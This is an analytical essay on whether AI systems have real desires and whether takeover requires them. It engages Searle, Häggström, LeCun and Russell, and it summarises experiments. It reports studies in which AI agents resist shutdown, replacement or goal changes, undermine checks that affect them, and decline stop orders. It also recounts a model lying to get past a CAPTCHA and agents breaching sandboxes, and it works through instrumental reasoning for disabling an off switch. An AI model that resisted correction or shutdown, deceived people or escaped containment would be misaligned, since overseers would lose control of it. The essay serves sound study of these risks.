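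The formula applies equally well to a thermostat, so it doesn't separate real wanting from mere regulation. Levine's rewired thermostat, which goes on cooling a cold room, suggests a stricter test: whether a system keeps reaching its goal however people rewire its surroundings. To pass, the system would need some model of what causes what. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version of this, which Levine explains. If an agent's goal is known and it chooses almost perfectly under every change of a certain kind, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the relevant part of its environment. A chess engine would probably fail such a test, since it goes on playing ordinary chess even if the players agree that the first to lose all their pieces wins. If someone explains the new rule, a person can switch at once, and so can a language-model agent in many cases.

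Inferring desires from behaviour is difficult because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour always fits many combinations of goals and beliefs unless we make further assumptions. A man who walks into a downpour without an umbrella may want to get wet, or he may want to stay dry and not know that it is raining. More observation rules out some combinations but can't by itself settle which one is right. With people, we choose among the rest by assuming that they are much like us. That assumption is less reliable for a program, so researchers who want to know its goals also have to look inside it.

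### Aims that come from someone else

A common reply is that a machine's aims are not its own. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative one could have chosen, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. In Rehak's view, AI systems don't meet these conditions because people set their "intentions" from outside. The systems then behave deterministically, apart from any random numbers the developers chose to include. When a system doesn't serve its purpose, its makers adjust it, as they would any other tool.

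Some of these conditions are weaker obstacles than others. Rehak says that AI systems have no internal representation of the situation, but Othello-GPT seems to have one of the board it plays on. Determinism is a problem for machines only if it is also one for people, and almost 60% of philosophers in a recent survey that List cites thought that free will is compatible with it. Consciousness is a serious requirement, and nobody knows whether any AI meets it. But people often act on what they want without consciously deciding to, such as when they reach for a glass of water while reading.

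The remaining objection is that an AI's aims come from outside it. A purpose given from outside isn't enough for an aim, but it doesn't prevent one either. A corkscrew's purpose came entirely from its designer, and the corkscrew wants nothing, because nothing in it represents an open bottle or steers towards one. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge didn't choose that aim either, but he plans around it, and if the enemy cuts off one approach he watches another. He would defend the bridge just as well if he forgot who gave the order. People also don't choose to be hungry or afraid of heights. Evolution gave us those, and parents and teachers gave us many of our other wants and fears.

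Watanabe made a subtler version of the objection. He granted that once somebody has set an objective, a machine can pursue it as well as a man can. But he argued that a man's objectives derive from his values, and that the machine "can never get at the source". A soldier, for example, can ask whether a bridge is worth dying for. Dreyfus agreed with the conclusion but complained that Watanabe had not shown why values couldn't be vague objectives, which a programmer could represent as a region on a scale.

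Whether an agent can question its aim is important for deciding whom to blame, but an agent can have an aim without being able to question it. A fanatic whose teachers have left him unable to doubt his mission still has a mission, and the fact that it came from them does not make the people he is hunting any safer.

Rehak also worries that calling AI systems agents distracts attention from the companies that build and use them. This is a good reason to be careful with the term in court, but the law can hold an owner responsible for a dog's bite without denying that the dog wanted to bite.

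### The four cases compared

The table applies each standard to the four cases. The entries for the language-model agent are the most open to dispute.

| What wanting or agency requires | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language-model agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs that come from a body (Dreyfus) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Caring what becomes of oneself (Haugeland) | No | No | No sign that anyone can check | Yes |
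| Manufacturing oneself (Jaeger) | No | No | No | Yes |
| A will, as a capacity of a living nervous system (Landgrebe and Smith) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Intentions of one's own and conscious decisions (Rehak) | No | No | No, though consciousness is disputed | Yes |
| Being predictable as a rational agent (Dennett) | Barely | Yes | Yes, in many tasks | Yes |
| A represented target that explains the action (List) | Barely | Yes | Yes, if the target is stable | Yes |
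| Still reaching the goal after a rewiring (Levine) | No | Mostly not | Often | Usually |

The sceptics' five rows look almost identical only because the one living thing among the cases is a human being. A rabbit would pass for Dreyfus and Jaeger but fail Haugeland's test of responsibility. If engineers built a robot that found its own energy, made its own spare parts and broke down for good if it stopped doing so, Jaeger would have to reconsider, and Dreyfus might ask what satisfied it. Landgrebe and Smith would still say no as long as a computer was running it, and Rehak would ask who had set its goals.

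## Whether takeover requires real desires

Searle applied his view of the mind to AI takeover in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a review in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. One of the books he reviewed was *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle replied that the prospect of such machines rising up and killing us "all by themselves" was "not a real danger", because computers have no desires to act on.

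### Malice and motivation

Searle's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence that set out to destroy us out of malice would need a real malicious motivation.
2. Nothing can have a real motivation without being conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So there is no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up against us by themselves.

He anticipated the objection that only the machine's behaviour matters. He agreed that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody cares whether a computer that flies an aeroplane or wins at chess is conscious. But he thought that if we are worried about a malicious superintelligence, it is important that "the malicious motivation should be real".

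Hardly any of Searle's argument depends on what he could imagine. His second and third premises come from his theory of the mind, including the Chinese room. He even found it "easy to imagine" a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognise. Those robots would have no desires. So Searle accepted that machines without desires could kill people, and denied only that they could start doing so without a person choosing it.

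The first premise is true, but only because it is about malice, and Bostrom's warning was not. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. He thought it could have "true intentionality", but he did not assume so. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Russell worried that people would give a machine an objective that omitted something they cared about. A system that optimises such an objective will often push whatever it omits to an extreme value, which is how Wiener's bottle factory bankrupts its owner.

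Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, responded to Searle's claim that if the inner processes are wrong, the resulting behaviour "is irrelevant". Hibbard objected that Searle had it backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle had a point about building an artificial brain, which was his subject in that passage. But someone crossing the road in front of a self-driving car cares only about what the car does.

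### Rooks and paperclips

The mathematician Olle Häggström gave a fuller reply in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* He doesn't find the Chinese room convincing, but he grants it for the sake of argument and tries to show that Searle's conclusion about an uprising still doesn't follow.

Häggström starts from Searle's concession that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. If Searle is right, this duplicate has no real beliefs or desires. But it must contain computational structures that function as beliefs and desires do in the brain, or it wouldn't behave the same way. Häggström calls these structures z-beliefs and z-desires. The "z" stands for "zombie", and he adapted the terms from a 1994 paper by Todd Moody.

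People form new desires all the time. Someone might come to want Manchester United to win the league, or to want humanity wiped out. The duplicate can therefore form the corresponding z-desires. Häggström concludes that Searle must accept this or withdraw his concession about duplicates.

Häggström turns to chess programs for readers who find brain duplicates too speculative. A chess program calculates possible sequences of moves and scores the position at the end of each one, using a function with many adjustable numbers. It tunes these numbers by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the values that win. It may end up giving a high score to positions that combine certain pawn structures with doubled rooks on the c-file, meaning both rooks on the third column from the left, where they support each other. In Häggström's terms, the program's ultimate z-desire is to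 win, and it has now formed a z-desire to double its rooks, which no programmer told it to do. If Searle is right, the program doesn't want anything, but its rooks still go to the c-file, and Häggström calls the "z-" prefix "utterly inconsequential".

Häggström then applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. A machine programmed to make as many paperclips as it can becomes superintelligent and works out that it could turn the whole galaxy into paperclips, but that people would try to stop it. It therefore forms an instrumental desire to wipe out humanity, without hating anyone. Searle would say that the machine has only z-desires and makes only z-decisions. Häggström asks why a superintelligence could not form this z-desire unsupervised, when existing chess programs already form theirs.

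The doubled rooks example answers Searle's view that a conscious mind had to choose the killing, which his own example of killer robots did not refute. Nobody chose the doubled rooks. They resulted from a procedure that someone had set up for another purpose, and a harmful plan could arise in the same way.

The chess example doesn't show that such a plan is likely. A chess program considers only legal moves on a 64-square board, whereas a paperclip maximiser would need a good model of people and institutions, a goal that stayed stable as it became more capable, and a way to carry out its plan. A sceptic can doubt all three, but these are doubts about engineering and don't depend on the claim that computers lack real desires.

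Häggström's reply also doesn't depend on whether z-desires differ from desires. Dennett would say that a state that does everything a desire does is a desire. If so, the machine has real desires, and Searle's premise that it has none is false.

### Searle's best answer

Searle's strongest answer to Häggström comes from a distinction he drew in the same review. He called features of the world observer-independent, or intrinsic, if they exist whatever anyone thinks, and observer-relative if they depend on people's attitudes. In an article on Searle's review, The Hedgehog Review (2014) gives mountains and molecules as examples of the first kind and money and marriage as examples of the second.

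Searle thought that a machine's computations were observer-relative. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes his example. When Searle adds 2 and 2 in his head, he is adding, whatever anyone else thinks. When his pocket calculator does the same sum, only the electrical changes inside it are intrinsic, and they count as addition because people interpret them that way. In Preston's reconstruction of the argument, computation is defined by syntax, and nothing in physics makes a voltage a symbol, so both syntax and computation are observer-relative. *Searles Revised Argument Were not in Syntax anymore* reproduces a summary in which Searle wrote that computation "is not discovered in the physics, it is assigned to it".

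This gives him an answer to Häggström, although he doesn't seem to have used it. A z-desire is by definition a computational state. If computation exists only relative to an interpreter, so do z-desires, and the chess program has a z-desire about its rooks only in the sense that a banknote has value. If z-desires exist only in our description of a machine, they could hardly cause it to try to destroy us.

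But Searle also wrote that the changes in a computer's electronic states are "absolute or observer independent". Those changes move the rooks, and in a computer connected to a factory or a bank they also move steel and money. A mousetrap is a mousetrap only because people made it and use it to catch mice, but that doesn't change what it does to a mouse. A banknote would stop buying things if everybody forgot what money was, because it works only through people who recognise it. A computer that controls a furnace doesn't depend on people in that way, and it keeps controlling the furnace when everyone has gone home.

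We can therefore describe the paperclip maximiser in words that Searle would not object to, using only facts that don't depend on an observer. It is a physical system whose electrical states change in ways that lead to more paperclips. If somebody blocks one way of making paperclips, the states change so that the system makes them another way. If somebody tries to switch it off, the states change so that the attempt fails.

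Searle's example of an artificial heart also counts against him here. He pointed out that an artificial heart has to pump blood, which a computer model of a heart can't do, and concluded that an artificial brain would have to duplicate the causal powers of a real one. A reply in The Hedgehog Review argued that an artificial heart duplicates only some of what a heart does. It keeps the patient alive, even though it may not skip a beat in a moment of terror. An AI that took over would likewise need only some of the brain's powers, such as planning and getting things done. Unlike a simulated heart, which can't pump blood, a computer connected to the world can exercise those powers itself.

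The blog post calls Searle's distinction something like "a semantic quibble", which is too harsh. Whether a machine really wants anything matters to whether it is to blame for what it does and whether we could wrong it by switching it off. If Searle's theory is right, computers won't intentionally destroy us out of their own desires, but that gives us no reason to think we are safe.

A defender of Searle could still argue that states which only imitate desires will be too shallow or unstable to sustain a long campaign against human wishes. Searle didn't argue for this. Researchers can test the claim, though no definition of desire can settle it.

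### Do models pursue the goals people give them?

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. On this definition, an unskilled model that fully uses its relevant capabilities is more goal-directed than a skilled model that leaves some of them unused.

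They gave eight models tasks with three to five imaginary blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings had a random error of about 10%, so it needed to take several and average them. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated how well it would build if it used the same skill in the larger task, and calculated

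goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-capability score − random score).

A tower of two randomly chosen blocks is 15 centimetres tall on average. If a model would average 17 centimetres by fully using its skill but actually averages 16.5, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

Most of the models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait. These models are now old, so the scores matter less than the method. The method also measures only how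 well a model pursues a goal that someone has given it.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15. As a control, they rotated and reflected the grids or swapped the start and the goal, which doesn't change a maze's difficulty. The model did equally well on these altered grids, so it wasn't just relying on habits such as moving to the right.

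In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Fetching the key is a simple instrumental goal, although the prompt had explained what keys and doors did. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another test, where one of two equally short paths had a useless key on it, the model took the key in about two-thirds of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key. A perfectly goal-directed agent would have ignored the key. Perhaps the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys should be collected.

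The team also trained probes on the model's internal activity, as other researchers had done with Othello-GPT. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, along with several steps of the plan. The model's moves mostly fitted this map. So the agent does seem to represent a target that helps explain its actions, as List's definition of a desire requires. But a useless key can distract it from that target.

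### Are their preferences consistent?

An agent pursuing a plan of its own over several years would presumably need fairly stable preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested for such preferences in 23 language models by making them choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest. The study also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, giving every outcome an average value with some random variation around it. These functions predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models', and the study concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

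Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, thought this test was too easy, since a utility function can often be fitted to a fixed set of choices. They asked whether the preferences carried over to new cases. Someone who prefers a week by the sea to a new bicycle should still prefer the week by the sea if the hotel gets better. They took statements from the earlier study and wrote a "ladder" for each, made up of seven versions ordered from least to most desirable. To make sure that any inconsistency came from the models and not the ladders, they had another model check the order of the versions and kept only the 100 ladders that passed.

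Each model then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with the order of the two options reversed in half the trials. This gave 3,000 sequences of seven win rates for each model. A sequence passed if the win rate never fell as the versions improved. The table shows the share that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

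| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less consistent than Mini either way, so consistency didn't simply grow with size. Even in the best case, about a quarter of the sequences contained a reversal. This is a strict test, because one small dip is enough to fail. If seven different win rates came in random order, only one sequence in 5,040 would pass, so even Nano's choices were far from random. (Some sequences may have passed because they were flat, as when a model always picked the other statement.)

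These results count against the idea that current models have a single settled set of values. They are weaker evidence that a model couldn't pursue one goal effectively. A chess engine can win games even though it has no preferences about anything except chess positions.

### Decisions that affect the agent

Other experiments test what a model does when a decision threatens its own work. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained models on three "constitutions", or lists of principles. The first was a generic list for a helpful and harmless assistant. The second described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, with projects and dignity of its own. The third described a subordinate agent that accepts human authority over its goals. In each case, a model criticised and rewrote sample answers using the principles, and the researchers then trained on the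 revised answers.

One study tested behaviour in 240 scenarios where the model worked as an assistant at a fictional organisation. The model read staff messages reporting a decision about its work, such as a plan to replace it, change its goals, reduce its access to tools or make it seek approval before acting. Another AI model then judged whether it acted against the decision. Versions of Qwen3.5-35B trained to be virtuous acted against the decision significantly more often than versions trained to be subordinate, and the result held for the larger Mistral Large.

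The researchers also ran a control on a smaller model, Mistral-7B, using 779 statements on topics such as wanting power or independence from human oversight. They started with a model that already had generic safety training. More training of the same kind made no significant difference to how many of the risky positions it endorsed, while virtuous training increased the number and subordinate training reduced it. So the effects depended on the content of the principles, not just on the extra training. However, the subordinate models were also the most willing to help people do harm.

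The behavioural score counts both serious misconduct and polite requests that managers reconsider, which many employers would welcome. The experiment shows that developers can make this kind of resistance more or less common by changing the character they train into a model, but not that models resist because they want to survive.

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from six developers without retraining them. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated person gave an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. The researchers counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse such a change as self-preservation, and made no claim about intent. An AI judge rated the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules applied to a log of its actions determined whether the change had gone through. A second judge agreed with the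 first on 96.1% of the episodes.

Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those the change didn't happen. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to encourage it. In the basic versions, all eight pressures they had identified pushed towards self-preservation. They then lowered one pressure at a time in 12 scenarios. Threatening the agent with restriction instead of permanent deletion had the biggest effect, cutting the share of episodes where it blocked the change from 24% to 12%.

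*SysAdmin* (2026) reports that in about 40% of runs, GPT-5.2 declined an order to stop work on the grounds that the order was unverified.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 earlier studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for agency and for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The studies mostly pointed towards these properties, but none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues add that it may be impossible to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without taking irresponsible risks.

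### Role-play, instructions and stories

One sceptical explanation for these results is that the model is playing a part. Ajayi and colleagues attribute to Murray Shanahan and others the view that a language model has no single identity and can take on any of a vast number of characters. On this view, an agent that resists replacement would be playing a character who does so. The experiment with constitutions fits this view well, since agents given different principles behaved differently.

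Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent may only be role-playing, but point out that it can still cause real harm if it has tools. An agent that plays a saboteur on a company's computers does real damage, unlike an actor who pretends to poison a drink. Role-play would still matter for takeover, because a character that disappears when the prompt changes can't easily carry out a plan that takes months. Different copies of a model may also be playing different characters, so they might not all cooperate.

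Another explanation is that the prompt supplied the goal. Amanda Gefter's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) discusses a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, and calls his account "wildly misleading". In his telling, GPT-4 could not solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a human worker online and pretended to have a vision impairment. Even in this version, the testers had set GPT-4 the puzzle, so the story showed that the model could lie to carry out a task, not that it had plans of its own.

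How well this explanation works depends on what the prompt contained. If the prompt contained an instruction to take the harmful step, the experiment shows only that the model follows instructions. But if the prompt supplied only the final goal and the model found the harmful step itself, the experiment is much closer to what Bostrom had in mind, since his paperclip maximiser also got its goal from its makers.

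Another explanation is that models are trained on our stories. Gefter's essay argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. If a model has learned from fiction that threatened machines fight back, it may continue a scene about a threatened machine in the same way. This would explain resistance without assuming that the model has a goal that survival serves. We would then expect less resistance in ordinary office settings that don't resemble these stories.

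Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that it was "complete and absolute nonsense" to fear that AI systems would come alive, realise that people were exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He is probably right about that story, but like the one Searle rejected, it depends on consciousness and resentment, and a paperclip maximiser needs neither. Kaplan also compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says AI agents are another matter. That fits the experiments, in which the harm comes from what agents do with their tools.

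### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful experiments keep the decision the same and change who or what it affects. An agent only trying to finish its task should resist losing a tool it needs, but accept its own removal if the work can go on without it. An agent acting out a story about a machine fighting for its life should give up the tool and resist its own removal. Zhang and colleagues built four sets of scenarios of this kind.

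The results support more than one explanation. When a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of episodes. When its memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, it resisted in 54%. In another set, agents opposed a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%). Much of what looks like self-preservation in these cases is probably concern for the work or for the people who depend on it. But in the other two sets, agents undermined a check or a test more often when the result would affect them (21% versus 7% in one set, 24% versus 5% in the other), and the task alone doesn't easily explain that difference.

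These comparisons can't distinguish between a character learned from stories and a lasting goal of survival, because either could lead an agent to resist its own removal. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with and one without stories of machines that resist being switched off, and run both through the same scenarios. If only the copy trained on the stories protected itself, the stories would be the likely cause. If both copies protected themselves, but only when staying switched on helped them finish the task, survival would be an instrumental goal. If both did so even when it didn't help, survival would look more like a final goal. It would be hard to remove all the relevant text, though, because published accounts of experiments like these describe the same behaviour.

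## The claim that AI would have no reason to dominate

An agent may resist shutdown simply because it can't finish its task once it is off. LeCun and Zador left this possibility out of *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), where they argued that AI would have no motive to take over. They were willing to suppose that machines might one day be superintelligent, but said that even a sentient AI "wouldn't" want to take over the world.

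### The argument from evolution

Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The drive to dominate comes from evolution by natural selection.
2. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection.
3. Intelligence alone does not supply the drive.
4. So AI systems will not seek to dominate us.

LeCun and Zador supported the premise about intelligence with observations of animals. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, and they live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The males fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In their view, people associate dominance with intelligence because our ancestors were often violent primates who used intelligence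 to gain rank.

This is decent evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. But the premises show only that AI won't have an evolved drive, while the conclusion is that it won't seek to dominate at all. People who clear rainforest to grow palm oil destroy the homes of orangutans because they want to use the land for profit, and they don't need any drive to dominate orangutans to do it.

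An AI could get a motive for takeover in several other ways. Someone might give it that aim on purpose, or it might pick the aim up from human writing. Training and competition might favour systems that gather power. Or the AI might work out that power would help it with some other goal. LeCun and Zador needed to rule out all of these. They did expect people to turn AI into weapons, but thought the robots would "remain under our command". They also wrote that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, which leaves open what it might do to reach them. Otherwise, they relied on asking why an AI would want to take over. That question persuades only readers who can't think of an answer, so this step of the argument rests on a failure to conceive of something, even though the premises don't.

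The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument with a joke. In a passage that the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress, Pinker denies that any law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors". He adds that we know of one advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect: "They're called women." The example refutes the claim that intelligence must lead to conquest. But Boudry points out in a footnote that women also have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let other people tamper with their life goals. An AI with those two traits would be hard to correct, even if it had no interest in conquest.

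In October 2026, Cashmore argued in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* that we imagine AI rising against us because we attribute human emotions and drives to machines that don't have them. But Cashmore allowed that a system that modified its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies towards self-preservation without feeling anything, which partly answers the question in the title.

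The science writer Philip Ball objects mainly to how people discuss the risk. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) complained that nobody asked Evan Hubinger of Anthropic how he arrived at his estimate of a more than 10% risk of extinction within a decade. Ball also thinks such talk draws attention away from fraud and deepfakes and shifts responsibility from companies to their products. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote that the real counter-argument is about the framing, not probabilities. These complaints are fair, particularly the one about the missing derivation, but they don't address whether an AI could have a motive to dominate. A disaster can happen even if a company is entirely to blame for it.

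### Fetching the coffee

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the idea of instrumental convergence, the claim that instrumental goals such as survival and acquiring resources are useful for very different final goals. This offers a reason for seeking power that does not depend on evolution. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, other researchers asked him about this idea. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion.

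Stuart Russell described a toy model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human in the model has a small probability of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. With a reward of 1 for the coffee and a 0.01 probability of being switched off, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it, so the best plan is to press it. Russell stressed that the robot has "no built-in survival instinct" and that its only goal is to fetch the coffee.

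This follows by simple arithmetic within the model, but Zador questioned how well the model fits the world, because killing people is risky and they would retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 5% chance that somebody would stop the robot, its expected reward would fall to 0.95, and it would do better to leave the button alone. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have many gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's points are good reasons to doubt that the robot would kill anyone, but it would still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

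LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world, where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked why we would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. He also argued that the robot would lose its interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers could add new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour. Even a superintelligent machine, he said, would be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine built only to neutralise it would win if it had similar computing power.

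A penalty can remove the coffee robot's incentive to press the button. If the robot loses 0.5 for pressing it, its expected reward for doing so drops from 1 to 0.5, below the 0.99 it gets by ignoring the button. Any penalty above 0.01 is enough, but it covers only the button. The robot would still gain by locking the door or hiding its off switch, and the designer would have to think of those too. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats to add each one to an objective.

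LeCun and Russell also drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, because the company had dealt with the bad effects when they appeared. Both are partly right, since even capable engineers choose bad objectives and can often replace them later. But Facebook's software did not try to keep its old objective, so the case is little evidence about a system that would.

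By this stage LeCun was defending a different claim from the one in the article. His argument now allowed for AI to have a source of dangerous motives, as long as competent designers would remove it. That is a forecast about engineers and doesn't depend on dangerous motives being inconceivable. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take such an existential risk. Bengio also worried that someone might release a dangerous AI through stupidity or greed, however good the available safeguards were.

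LeCun also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But an animal that lives alone and finds its own fruit has little to gain from dominating its neighbours, so instrumental convergence wouldn't predict that it would try. People also pursue some instrumental goals very hard, such as saving for ten years to buy a house.

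### LeCun's position since 2019

LeCun is still unworried, but the reasons he emphasises have shifted. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* describes a later post in which he repeated that people wrongly equate intelligence with dominance, and noted that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a session in which he proposed AI systems that pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails, which he believes would make them safe by construction. In a conversation published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

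In the autumn of 2026, LeCun addressed the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He considers such incidents totally preventable, and said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

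LeCun may be right about all of this, but it weakens his reply to Russell, which assumed that people able to build powerful AI would be competent enough to include safeguards. LeCun now says that a leading developer failed to do so. An agent that does exactly what somebody asked can also still be dangerous, as Russell's robot example was meant to show.

In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule us. He thought that developing AI with proper safety standards would be safer than building jet aircraft. These reasons don't depend on an AI's motives, so if they hold, they hold even for an AI that badly wanted power.

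### One outcome or three

Russell's robot has a known goal, but instrumental convergence is supposed to apply even to agents whose goals are unknown. A small example shows why it might.

Suppose an agent has to choose between a left branch, which leads to outcome A, and a right branch, which lets it choose later between outcomes B, C and D. We know nothing about how the agent ranks the four outcomes, so we treat all 24 possible orders as equally likely. It goes left only if A is its favourite, which happens in 6 of the 24 orders, so the probability that it goes right is 75%. If the right branch offered 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99%.

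Suppose each agent's favorite outcome is picked at random from four, A, B, C and D. A is what happens if the agent accepts shutdown, and B, C and D are things it could bring about by staying on. Three-quarters of these agents avoid shutdown, although none of them cares about staying on for its own sake.

This is a weak forecast about real AI systems because developers don't draw goals at random. Suppose training makes A the agent's favourite 90% of the time and leaves its ranking random otherwise. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5%. Better training would lower it further, and we can't learn from the example how good the training will be.

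The right branch is also free, whereas resisting shutdown could fail and make things worse. To include this, give each of the four outcomes a value between 0 and 1, drawn independently with every value equally likely. Let p be the probability that an attempt to stay on fails, and let failure be worth 0. The agent should make the attempt if A is worth less than 1 − p times the best of the other three. Since A's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that it falls below some number in that range is equal to that number. The best of three such values averages 3/4, so

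P(agent tries to stay on) = (1 − p) × 3/4.

If attempts never fail, three in four agents try, as before. That falls to half if a third of attempts fail, and to 37.5% if half fail. Adding more outcomes to the right branch can't raise the probability that an agent tries above 1 − p, where p is the chance of failure. Zador's point about retaliation therefore matters a lot for weak agents and much less for an agent that expects to succeed.

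An agent can keep its options open without dominating anyone. Someone who buys a refundable train ticket has more options and takes nothing from the other passengers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody dominates anybody. But if the friends want different toppings and won't give way, one of them can get their choice only if the others can't prevent it.

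### What Tarsney proved

Two philosophers had already criticised the formal case for instrumental convergence. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them, while Thorstad argues that the theorems reinforcement learning researchers have proved about power-seeking don't show what they are supposed to show. Some of those theorems make quite specific assumptions. One concerns an agent that allocates resources between separate regions, with fixed rules for how each region changes. Both critics argued that the case for expecting AI to seek power had not been made, but neither claimed to have shown that it won't.

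Tarsney looked for a more general result. In this model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of three or more outcomes, and the number of outcomes is finite. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random in a weak sense: we favour no outcome in advance, we rule out no assignment of utilities, and we assume that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

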